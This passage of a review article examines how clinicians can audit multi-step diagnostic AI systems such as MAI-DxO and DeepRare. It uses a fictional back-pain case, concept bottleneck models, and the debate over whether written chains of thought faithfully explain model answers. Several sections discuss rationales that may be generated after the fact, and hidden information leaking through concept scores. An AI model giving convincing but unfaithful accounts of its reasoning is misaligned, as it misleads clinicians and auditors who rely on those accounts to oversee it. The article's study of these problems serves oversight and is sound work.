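# Auditing and explaining multi-step AI diagnosis: what a record of the reasoning steps can and cannot show clinicians

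## How a multi-step diagnostic system works and why it is hard to audit

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that proposes which disease accounts for a patient's symptoms and test results. Older programs usually did one narrow job, such as estimating the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Newer ones often build on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in response to text. Many of these newer programs work as a diagnostic chain, in which each step's output feeds the next. One step reads the patient's record, another searches the medical literature, another lists possible diseases, and the last gives a diagnosis. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe such a system as an orchestrated sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, and argue that evaluation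 has to move from the single model to the reliability of the whole sequence.

Auditing a diagnostic chain means examining one of its runs to work out how it reached its answer and whether anyone should act on that answer. A doctor at the bedside may have a minute or two to do this, while a hospital committee may have several weeks after something has gone wrong. Both depend on the trace, the stored record of the run's inputs, calls to models and other software tools, intermediate outputs and final answer. A trace may also contain a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, the physician David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine says that with some recent models "it appears to be that they're thinking out loud almost". He is right to hedge,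 because researchers disagree about how closely the written text matches the computation that produces the answer.

### A constructed case

The patient and the diagnostic chain in this example are fictional. A 61-year-old man with rheumatoid arthritis comes to an emergency department with back pain that has worsened over ten days. The triage note includes the words "fever since Monday". He has taken paracetamol, and his temperature on arrival is 37.1 °C. A five-step diagnostic chain processes his record.

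1. *Extract findings from the record.* The model writes: back pain for ten days, worse at night; rheumatoid arthritis; no fever.
2. *Retrieve evidence.* The search runs on back pain without fever in older adults. It returns genuine guideline passages on slipped discs and on fractures of weakened vertebrae.
3. *List hypotheses.* The model lists vertebral fracture, slipped disc and muscle strain.
4. *Interpret tests.* C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is high. Rheumatoid arthritis can raise it, and nothing in the list of findings suggests an infection, so the model puts the result down to the arthritis.
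5. *Rank diagnoses.* Vertebral fracture comes first.

The closing rationale might read: "Progressive back pain without fever, in a patient whose known arthritis accounts for the raised inflammatory marker, favours a mechanical cause." This is clear and medically literate, but it misses a spinal infection, which can damage the spinal cord if treated late. Steps 2 to 5 are all reasonable given their inputs, so a reviewer who looked only at those steps would find little to correct. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent outputs can amplify false premises in this way.

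The extraction step deserves attention, though it is easy to overlook because it seems clerical. It compresses a text that already leaves things out. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with physicians and a survey of 39 of them to argue that a clinical note is a compressed and selective account of what the doctor was thinking, shaped by time pressure and billing. They also argue that AI-generated notes often drop the time course, which includes details such as "since Monday".

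### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a real system of this type for which its developers have published a detailed description. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint from Microsoft AI, introduced it together with a test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). An orchestrator is a layer of software above a language model that coordinates the steps of a task. MAI-DxO receives two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask questions about the history and examination, order tests by name, or commit, once, to a diagnosis. A single language model plays five doctors:

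- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest conditions in order of probability and revises the list after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best separate the leading hypotheses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, points to contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship asks for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little.
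- Dr. Checklist silently checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel settles on one action after an exchange that Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate". It commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold.

No patients took part in the test. The researchers turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the journal selects for difficulty and teaching value, into interactive puzzles. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, had access to the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and released findings only on request. When the file contained no result for a requested test, the Gatekeeper generated one that fitted the case, without marking it as made-up. The researchers had first tried the reply "Not Available", but found that it revealed which lines of inquiry the case report had not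 followed. Another model, the Judge, compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, with four or more counting as correct. Physicians checked both models. They flagged 8 of 508 Gatekeeper responses as potentially problematic, and their verdicts on 56 MAI-DxO diagnoses agreed with the Judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

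The main results for the AI systems used OpenAI's o3 model and cover all 304 cases. The 21 physicians worked on the 56 most recent.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost configuration | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

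When the system ran on o3 with no budget limit, the panel of five doctors raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and cut costs by about 40%. Accuracy rose more with weaker models. So with a strong model, most of the diagnostic skill seems to come from the model itself, and the debate among the five doctors mainly saves money. This matters for auditing because the debate is the part that people can read.

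The physicians in the comparison were generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, in case they found the published cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that such conditions leave out the complexity of real practice. Nori and colleagues note that the case set contains no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

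The work was still under peer review in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. *Science* published a revised study on 22 October 2026, now using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying model. According to passages of the paper quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the journal cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% against 46.8% on 325 emergency department cases from the MIMIC-IV-ED hospital database. The 36.1% is for physicians who could consult reference works; those without them scored 22%. The critics therefore had a point about the test conditions, but the remaining gap is wide. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as "more than twice as accurate", while other headlines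 put the figure at four times. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that the system's tests cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians'.

The new study was a simulation in which another AI agent supplied details from existing records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Microsoft plans a first hospital test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Webtekno's *Microsoft’un Yapay Zekâsı, Doktorları Geride Bıraktı!*, that hospital's emergency department supplied the second case set, so success there would not show how well the system performs elsewhere.

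### What a clinician may be shown

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of MAI-DxO, claim that orchestration "promotes auditability". The preprint measured only accuracy and cost, so it did not test that claim. How much a reader can audit depends on which parts of a run are shown. There are four main kinds of parts, and the transcript of one run, which Nori and colleagues printed in full, contains examples of most of them. The patient in that run is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around her heart, blood vessels and kidneys.

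A *record of actions* lists the questions the system asked, the searches it ran, the tests it ordered and the replies it received. In the printed case, the record begins with three rounds of five questions and continues with blood tests, a biopsy and X-rays. If the surrounding software writes this record automatically, it can establish what happened and in what order. A model's statement that it consulted a guideline cannot establish that it did, because the model can produce that statement whether or not a search took place.

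*Cited evidence* is a reference that the reader can open. Some systems, such as DeepRare for rare diseases, attach references to their reasoning. A citation can show that a source exists and supports the claim next to it, but not that the source influenced the answer or applies to this patient. In the constructed case, the guideline passages are genuine but concern people without fever. Linking each extracted finding to its source line in the note would have been more useful there, because a reader who clicked on "no fever" would have seen "fever since Monday".

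This second type of link records provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from and how it was changed. The MAI-DxO transcript shows why provenance matters. The panel first ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the top diagnosis and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The level came back normal, and the panel then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of white blood cells, to first place and IgG4-related disease to third. The printed version labels the normal IgG4 result as synthetic, along with nine of the fifteen answers to the opening questions. Neither the system nor the physicians saw such labels during a run. Without them, the record would look like an ordinary work-up in which a laboratory result changed the doctors' minds.

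An *intermediate output* is the result of one step that a later step takes as its input, such as the list of findings in the constructed case or the ranked hypotheses in MAI-DxO. A clinician can compare it with the patient or the chart to see whether that step was right. For the man with back pain, this takes seconds if the interface displays the list and someone thinks to check the most ordinary finding on it.

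*Written reasoning* covers chains of thought and the rationales that accompany an answer. In the MAI-DxO transcript it is a line or so per doctor. Dr. Challenger, for example, notes that bone involvement could favour Erdheim-Chester disease but that "serum IgG4 first is quicker & cheaper". In principle written reasoning could establish the most, namely why the system gave its answer, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the answer. A reader can judge from the text whether the reasoning is plausible, meaning convincing, but not whether it is faithful, since unfaithful reasoning can also be convincing.

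### Three audit questions

An auditor may want to know what happened, why the system gave this answer, or whether the answer is right. People often confuse these questions, but the back-pain case shows how different they can be.

A complete trace would record what happened at every step. For example, it would show that the extraction step produced "no fever" and that the search then ran on back pain without fever.

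The false "no fever" is an obvious possible reason the chain ranked a fracture first, but the trace alone can't show that it was the cause. The model might have ranked a fracture first for any 61-year-old with back pain, with or without fever. To find out, someone has to change the entry to "fever since Monday", run the later steps again and see whether the ranking changes. The extraction step's output also doesn't show why that step went wrong. The cause may have been the normal temperature on arrival or something else.

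Whether the diagnosis is right depends on the condition of the patient's spine, which clinicians can establish from a scan, a culture or the course of the illness over the next week, but not from the trace. SDBench could check a diagnosis immediately because its Judge had access to the published one, which no clinician has at the bedside. The Judge graded only the final diagnosis, so a run that reached the right disease for bad reasons would score as well as one based on sound reasoning.

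Suppose that changing the entry does move spinal infection to the top. Then the rationale that cited the absence of fever was faithful on that point, because the premise it named did drive the answer. The rationale was also plausible, but the diagnosis was still wrong. A faithful explanation can be an accurate account of how a system made a mistake. This one would still have been useful to a doctor who had felt the man's forehead, because it states the false premise plainly.

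### Why the answers are hard to get

The more steps a chain has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all the steps in a five-step chain are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With ten steps, the figure falls to about 60%. For all five steps to be right in 95% of cases, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

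Errors at different steps are rarely independent, though. One language model may perform every step, as in MAI-DxO, and whatever it misreads at one step it is likely to misread at another. A confusing record or an unusual disease makes every step harder. A step that receives a wrong input is also much less likely to be right about the patient. If each step is right in 95% of all cases, the share of cases with no error can lie anywhere between 75%, when no two errors fall in the same case, and 95%, when they always fall together. The 77% is therefore close to the lowest possible share, and real chains, whose errors cluster, probably do better on this measure. Clustering also makes auditing harder, because a checking step that tends to make the same errors as the step it checks will often miss them. The share of runs without errors is not the same as the share of correct diagnoses, because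 a later step may repair an earlier error, for instance by consulting the nurses' temperature chart, and some errors make no difference to the result.

The MAI-DxO transcript shows how a detail from one step can influence later ones. An early reply from the Gatekeeper, marked as synthetic in the printed version, listed desmopressin among the patient's medicines. Two turns later, the panel requested the reason for the prescription. The Gatekeeper's reply, also synthetic, was that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormonal disorder. These invented details fit the case, but a wrong detail could influence later steps in the same way.

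*Later steps can hide earlier errors.* By the end of the constructed case, three things seem to support the diagnosis of a fracture: a guideline passage, a list of mechanical causes and a reading of the blood test that fits those causes. All three depend on the same two words. A reader who treats them as separate pieces of evidence will be more confident at step 5 than the evidence at step 1 justified, and by then the original note may be several screens back.

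MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger is a partial remedy. Nori and colleagues inspected a number of cases by hand and found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model alone settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431, while the panel asked about hand sanitiser early and got it right for $795. But Dr. Challenger tests the panel's inferences rather than the findings behind them. A challenger that receives "no fever" as a finding has no basis for questioning it unless it also gets the original note. SDBench hardly tests this weakness, because its Gatekeeper supplies findings one by one in clean clinical language. Researchers have begun to build methods for locating the faulty step, known as failure attribution.

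*Runs that differ when repeated.* Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same patient can yield different questions, tests and diagnoses from one run to the next. The MAI-DxO results offer indirect evidence of this. The most accurate configuration combines several independent runs and cost $7,184, after adjusting for duplicate tests, against $4,735 for a single run. The two figures should have been about equal if every run had ordered the same tests, so the runs must have ordered different ones. A trace therefore documents only one run. This variation also complicates the experiment with the fever entry, since a changed ranking might be due to chance. The auditor has to repeat both versions often enough to tell a real effect from ordinary variation.

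The name MAI-DxO has covered several systems in about sixteen months. Its designers developed it mainly on GPT-4.1, reported their main results on o3 and used GPT-5 in the *Science* paper. Webtekno notes that the paper does not include newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers have run the same architecture on other models; *GraphDx* (2026) uses it as a baseline on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3. Nori and colleagues present the freedom to swap models as an advantage, since a hospital need not depend on any one of them. But an auditor's findings about one version may not hold for the next, and if the supplier has withdrawn the old model by the time a complaint arrives, nobody can rerun the case on it.

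When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary. A developer who builds a diagnostic chain on such a model can store only what the vendor returns. A system like MAI-DxO therefore has two layers of reasoning. The short lines from Dr. Challenger and the other personas are visible, but the model may have written much more before them that never reaches the trace. The visible layer also has gaps. In the printed transcript, the first three turns contain only questions, without reasons for asking them. The hypotheses are ranked but lack the probabilities that Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to keep, and Dr. Checklist is silent by design.

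*Traces are too long to read in clinic.* The printed transcript has 14 messages and is several pages long. Before the first blood test, a reader must get through fifteen questions and fifteen answers, many of them a paragraph long, and the configuration that combines several runs would multiply this. The physicians in the 2025 study spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a whole case, so reading the trace carefully could take much of the time a doctor might spend solving the case unaided. A language model could condense the trace for the clinician, but this would add another extraction step that could lose details such as "fever since Monday".

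## The case for showing clinicians the steps

Many researchers want diagnostic systems to show their steps despite these difficulties. Their main argument, which does not depend on access to the model, is that stated steps give a doctor something to check. A doctor who sees only "vertebral fracture" can accept the diagnosis or ignore it. If the system adds "back pain without fever", the doctor can ask the patient about fever, reread the triage note, or look up how often a spinal infection occurs without fever. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, argues that stated reasons also help a clinician work out why the system's suggestion differs from an expert's.

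On this view, a rationale is an argument about the patient, and a reader can judge an argument without knowing how its author arrived at it. So even an unfaithful rationale could help settle whether the diagnosis is right, if it makes claims someone can check.

### Rationales that imitate a doctor's

An early test of this idea used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) removed the multiple-choice options from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked the models for a diagnosis. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Four others each asked for a style of reasoning that doctors learn: narrowing a list of possible diseases, matching symptoms to diseases, working from physiology, or updating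 probabilities.

Each prompt contained two worked examples. In one from the probability version, a woman becomes breathless after a hip operation. Her chance of a fat embolism, in which droplets of fat block blood vessels, starts at 0.05%. It rises to 5% because of pinpoint bleeding in her skin, to 10% because she is confused, and to 60% because of the recent surgery. The example gives no basis for any of these numbers, though the steps look like a calculation.

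GPT-4 answered 76% of the questions correctly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and between 72% and 78% with the four clinical styles. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46% to 38% when it had to list possible diseases. Since the clinical styles did not improve either model's diagnoses, Savage and colleagues based their case on how a reader could use the written reasoning. They examined 100 of GPT-4's rationales and found false logic in 65% of those that led to wrong answers, compared with 18% of those that led to right ones.

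If 78% of the answers are right and these rates hold throughout, an answer has about a 50% chance of being right when its rationale contains a logical error and about an 89% chance when it doesn't. A logical error is therefore a good reason to recheck the diagnosis, but a clinician who trusted every answer without one would still accept a wrong diagnosis about one time in nine. To do even that well, the clinician would have to spot the errors as reliably as the researchers did.

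Savage and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 might reach its answer in some other way and then write it up in the requested style. This was one of their three explanations for its steady accuracy. Later researchers have tested this possibility by altering the written reasoning. The difference between 65% and 18% would be useful to a clinician even if GPT-4 did reach its answers in some other way.

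### AMIE and the comparison with doctors

In his 2025 essay *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny argues that doctors are often worse than reasoning models at setting out in ordinary language the steps and justifications behind their conclusions. He calls this ability "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from other kinds of transparency that developers and regulators may want, such as knowing how a system works internally, what data it learned from, or who is responsible for it. Much of a doctor's judgement rests on experience and mental shortcuts that the doctor can't fully put into words, and medicine has always coped by trusting doctors' training and asking them for reasons when it matters.

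His example is the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), Google's system for medical conversations and for planning care over several visits. One part of AMIE talks to the patient. Another works out what to do next, records the concerns and options it has considered, and links its recommendations to clinical guidelines. For a patient with a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland, it cited two sources that a doctor can open: a guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and an entry in the reference work BMJ Best Practice.

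Zohny also cites a blinded comparison of AMIE and primary care physicians that used simulated patients. Across three visits, reviewers judged that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were in line with guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of the physicians'. When asked which plan they would want for themselves or their family, they chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%, with no preference in the rest. These results concern the quality of the plans and don't show that the visible reasoning helped anyone judge them. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), which presents AMIE's results, acknowledges that agreement with guidelines is also a limited measure of quality. Guidelines often don't fit a particular practice, and experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do, so some of the physicians' lower score may reflect good judgement.

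Zohny writes that at least some of AMIE's deliberations may be "well-structured justifications generated after the fact", and adds that people rationalise their decisions too. The parallel is fair, but hospitals also rely on a doctor's exams, licences and record of results, not just the doctor's explanations. Zohny concludes that the links to guidelines may deserve more weight than the appearance of deliberation, because a reader can verify them.

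### How DeepRare works

DeepRare is designed around such links. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. Rare diseases are a natural place to try this. There are more than 7,000 of them, and patients often wait over five years for a diagnosis. Most doctors will never have seen the disease in question, so they have particular reason to want an explanation they can read.

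The system has three layers. The central layer is the host, a language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) with a memory bank that stores what the rest of the system finds. The middle layer is six "agent servers", programs that each handle one type of work with their own tools. The outer layer is the sources these programs use, including medical papers, disease databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases.

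1. *Standardise the findings.* A language model extracts the patient's abnormalities from the notes, and a second program matches each to the closest entry in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms. It discards any finding without a close enough match.
2. *Retrieve evidence.* The knowledge searcher runs the findings through web search engines, PubMed and rare-disease databases, and a smaller language model summarises the pages. The case searcher looks for earlier patients with similar findings.
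3. *Consult other programs.* Two existing diagnostic tools, and a language model working without any retrieved evidence, each propose diseases.
4. *Draft a list.* The host combines all this into five candidate diseases. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, a program called Exomiser ranks the variants and the host revises the list.
5. *Reflect.* The system searches for literature on each candidate disease, and the host then judges whether the diagnosis is correct. If it rejects every candidate, the run starts again with a wider search.
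6. *Write up.* The host produces a final ranked list of five diseases, with a few sentences of reasoning and numbered references for each.

Zhao and colleagues separately tested the first step, which is the same kind of extraction that went wrong in the constructed back-pain case. Physicians judged 13.1% of its outputs incorrect, compared with 58.4% when DeepSeek-V3 did the extraction from a simple prompt. In one error, the system shortened "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" to "hypoglycemia; seizures", which omits that the low blood sugar kept coming back. The host also receives the original notes when it drafts its diagnosis, to compensate for such losses.

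The main measure of accuracy is Recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct disease comes first on the list.

| Test | DeepRare | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public datasets, findings only | 57.18% | 33.39% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the next best) |
| 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 64.4% | 54.6% (five specialist physicians) |
| 168 Xinhua cases with genetic data | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser) |
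| 162 cases from a children's hospital in Hunan with genetic data | 63.6% | 58.0% (Exomiser) |

The 57.18% is an average of seven percentages, so a dataset of 40 cases counts as much as one of 2,283. If every case counts equally, the published results give about 44% for DeepRare and 28% for the runner-up. The lead shrinks from 24 points to about 15, which is still large. Accuracy ranged from 29% on records from a Boston hospital to 73% on cases that researchers had submitted to a public collection.

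The physicians in the second comparison each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases and could use search engines but no AI tools. Zhao and colleagues began with 200 cases and dropped 37 in which the physicians found too little information. According to the main text, both sides worked from the standardised list of findings, but according to a figure legend, they worked from the original outpatient notes. If the main text is right, the comparison did not test how well the two sides extract findings from a note.

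DeepRare's chain contributes much more than MAI-DxO's, where the panel of simulated doctors added only 3.3 points to a strong model. DeepRare's surrounding steps raised GPT-4o's average from 26.11% to 54.67% on five public datasets. In the dataset of 40 cases, adding only the search for similar patients raised GPT-4o from 2.5% to 62.5%. That is good evidence about causes, because the researchers changed one component and observed the effect. But it concerns the system's average behaviour, while a doctor wants to know what produced a particular patient's diagnosis.

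### What the 95.4% measured

The most quoted evidence for DeepRare's explanations is a review by ten specialist physicians. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports "95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains, confirming their validity and traceability". LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* likewise reports that the specialists agreed with the system's logic 95.4% of the time. Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation, instead reports that 95.4% of the cited evidence was reliable and relevant.

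The study's methods support Global Genes' account. Zhao and colleagues sampled 180 cases, and three of the ten physicians reviewed each one. The reviewers saw the patient's information, the system's diagnoses and the list of references. They marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case were accurate, and in at least half of the cases all of them were. In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues call this "evidence factuality", which is roughly right, but they then conclude that the intermediate reasoning steps are medically valid, although the reviewers were not asked to grade those steps.

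A score like this is still useful because it suggests that DeepRare rarely invents references, a known fault of language models. A list of relevant papers on an unfamiliar disease can also save a doctor time. The score doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right, since a sound paper about the wrong disease would satisfy the definition. But the reviewers may not have applied the definition consistently, because Zhao and colleagues say some references failed for being unrelated to the patient's true disease.

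The score also doesn't show whether the cited papers influenced the diagnosis, and the prompt for the final step gives some reason to doubt that they did. The host already has the draft list when it begins to write. It must name each disease first, then explain in three or four sentences why that disease fits, citing as many sources as it can. It must not list the reflection step as a source, so a verdict from that step could move a disease up the ranking without appearing in the references. These instructions don't prove that the rationales are unfaithful, but readers should treat each rationale as an argument in favour of its disease, because that is what the prompt asks for.

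Two of the failures that Zhao and colleagues print show errors a reader could catch. In one, a newborn with a dangerously high level of ammonia in the blood had died of CPS1 deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder. DeepRare ranked OTC deficiency, a closely related disorder, first. Its rationale cites reference 3 as support from similar cases, but the patient in reference 3 had propionic acidemia, a third disease. Reference 2 is a language model's earlier suggestion of OTC deficiency. A doctor who opened these two references would see that the support was thin. According to the published commentary, a urine test for orotic acid often separates the two enzyme disorders. DeepRare was not given the result, and its rationale doesn't suggest the test.

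In the other case, a patient had osteoporosis, deformed vertebrae and a low level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in building bone. Together these point to hypophosphatasia, a metabolic bone disease. DeepRare instead ranked Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease, first, based on muscle and joint pain and a positive antibody test that is common in many conditions. Its rationale for Sjögren's mentions neither the enzyme nor the bone problems. Anyone who compared the rationale with the list of findings could see the omission without access to the model, as advocates of visible steps promise. But the reader would need to know that the enzyme matters, and a doctor with that knowledge might not need DeepRare.

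The references in that case included a declaration on population policy and a study of head and neck cancer. Their PubMed identifiers, 12345678 and 23456789, look like placeholders that happen to belong to real papers. Before showing a link, DeepRare checks only that the address is well formed and the server responds, so a link to a real page on the wrong subject passes.

Zhao and colleagues also had specialists classify 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 82 the system had given the findings the wrong weight, in 77 it had chosen a disease that looks nearly the same, and in 31 it had chosen a related one. Only ten involved a factual error or a misuse of retrieved evidence. The specialists put each case in only one category, so faulty references may be undercounted. Still, a doctor who checked every citation would probably miss most of DeepRare's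 wrong diagnoses, because the most common error was in weighting the findings, which is hard to detect in a paragraph of prose.

### Building the answer from findings a clinician can correct

A more ambitious proposal is to design the system so that the visible findings determine the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older method for doing this. The first part of a concept bottleneck model, *g*, scores an image *x* on a fixed list of named findings, or concepts. The second part, *f*, receives only those scores and produces the prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)).

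Their medical example was the grading of knee arthritis from X-rays. The ten findings included bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint, which radiologists themselves use to assign the grade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second part calculates

severity = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.7 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification,

where each finding has a score from 0 to 3. The first part scores an X-ray at 1 for narrowing, 2 for bone spurs and 0 for calcification, which gives a severity of 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The severity drops to 0.6. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for the second part rather than a sum, but a correction works in the same way. The radiologist has fixed the error and has also learned how much the prediction depended on it, which a written rationale can't guarantee.

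On the knee X-rays, the best bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network, with typical errors of 0.42 and 0.44 of a grade respectively. They were less accurate on a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from photographs, in which the bottleneck models first predicted 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers simulated an expert by replacing some of the model's mistaken findings with the recorded ones, its accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

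These corrections can change the model's prediction, but they don't show what would happen if the knee itself changed. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

Koh and colleagues name a 2018 system for retinal disease by De Fauw and colleagues as a forerunner. Its first network turned a three-dimensional scan of the eye into a map of the tissues, including any pockets of fluid. A second network used the map to suggest diagnoses and how urgently the patient should see a specialist. An eye doctor could compare the map with the scan before accepting the advice.

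In *The Need to Move Beyond Explainability Toward Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zafari, Soliman and colleagues (2026) propose a longer sequence for mammography (breast X-rays). Most current systems go straight from image to diagnosis. Theirs would follow the radiologist's routine: find abnormalities, describe them in standard terms, match them across different views, compare them with earlier images, decide whether there is enough information, and then recommend what to do. The system would estimate breast density early and adjust the later steps accordingly, because radiologists read dense and fatty breasts differently. A wrong estimate would affect every later step, much as "no fever" did in the constructed case, but the estimate would also be an obvious point for a radiologist to intervene. This is a framework, not yet a tested system, and Zafari and colleagues acknowledge that existing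 datasets are inadequate for training one.

Chains of language models can borrow part of the design. DeepRare's web version shows the clinician the standardised findings before the diagnostic analysis begins and lets them add, change or remove terms. In the back-pain case, a screen like this would have let a clinician replace "no fever" before the search ran. But DeepRare's host also receives the original notes, so a finding that the clinician deletes from the list may still reach the host through the notes. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem in models that use both the findings and the raw image, where nobody can change one finding in isolation. Including the notes is useful because they may contain details missing from the list, whereas a system that makes corrections binding has to rely on the list being complete.

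### When information leaks past the findings

Even after the side channel is closed, the scores themselves can carry extra information. Suppose a knee model gives "bone spur" a score of 0.70 in ordinary cases and 0.74 when the image also contains a sign of severe disease that isn't on the list. The radiologist reads both scores as "probably a spur", but the second part of the model can learn to treat them differently. Researchers call this concept leakage. It makes the list of findings a less faithful account of the prediction, and it can also make corrections less reliable. A radiologist who changes 0.74 to 1 also removes the extra information, so the prediction may get worse even though the finding is now right.

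Leakage is most likely when the two parts learn together, because training then rewards the first part for anything that improves the final prediction. One remedy is to train them separately, with the second part learning from findings that human experts recorded. Because the second part isn't trained on the first part's scores, it can't learn a code hidden in them. When Koh and colleagues tried this, the error on the knees rose only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, but the error rate on the birds rose from 19.9% to 24.0%.

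A stricter remedy is to let the model mark each finding only as yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a hidden signal. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares such models with ones trained under a gentler penalty that limits how much information the scores can carry. The yes-or-no models leaked little hidden information, but they started from much lower accuracy and improved slowly when a simulated expert corrected only a few findings. The accuracy of the penalized models rose steadily with each group of findings the expert corrected. Early gains matter in a busy clinic, where clinicians are unlikely to correct many findings.

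Researchers can also test whether corrections work for the right reason. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the researchers raised the scores of attributes that were present in an image, then repeated the experiment with the attributes' names shuffled. The shuffled version did not do as well, so the benefit came from the match between each name and its score rather than from higher scores alone.

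These replies suggest that leakage is a manageable engineering problem, at least for images of birds and other everyday subjects, which most of the tests used. Medicine is harder because someone has to decide in advance which findings belong on the list, and experts have to label thousands of images with them. A finding left off the list can affect the prediction only through leakage.

If the ranking step in the back-pain case were a language model that received only the corrected list, the list would limit what could have influenced the answer, but the clinician still wouldn't know which entries did. For simpler models, *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) offers a formal way to find out. The method identifies a minimal set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's decision, so that every other patient with those findings would get the same decision.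 It then tests whether the model could have reached its diagnosis without the symptom that doctors regard as decisive. The method requires a fixed set of yes-or-no findings, which a language model reading free text doesn't have.

In practice, the clinician's attention may be the scarcest resource. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that emergency room staff can correct only a few findings per patient, so the system has to suggest which ones to check. The method of choosing them matters, because in tests on bird photographs a simple linear method did worse than picking at random. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead selects the findings whose change would be most likely to alter the prediction. A chain of language models could do something similar by reversing each extracted finding in turn, rerunning the later steps, and showing the clinician the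 findings whose reversal changes the leading diagnosis. For the man with back pain, "no fever" might then appear at the top of a short list.

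## The case that written reasoning does not explain the model

Reversing a finding and rerunning the later steps shows what a diagnosis depended on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reading the chain of thought is not enough to show this, though many developers hope to learn the same thing that way with less work. Their position paper draws together other researchers' experiments and adds a survey of how AI papers treat written reasoning. They accept that a chain of thought often improves a model's answers and gives people something to discuss, but they object to treating it, without further checks, as an account of why the model gave its answer.

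### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

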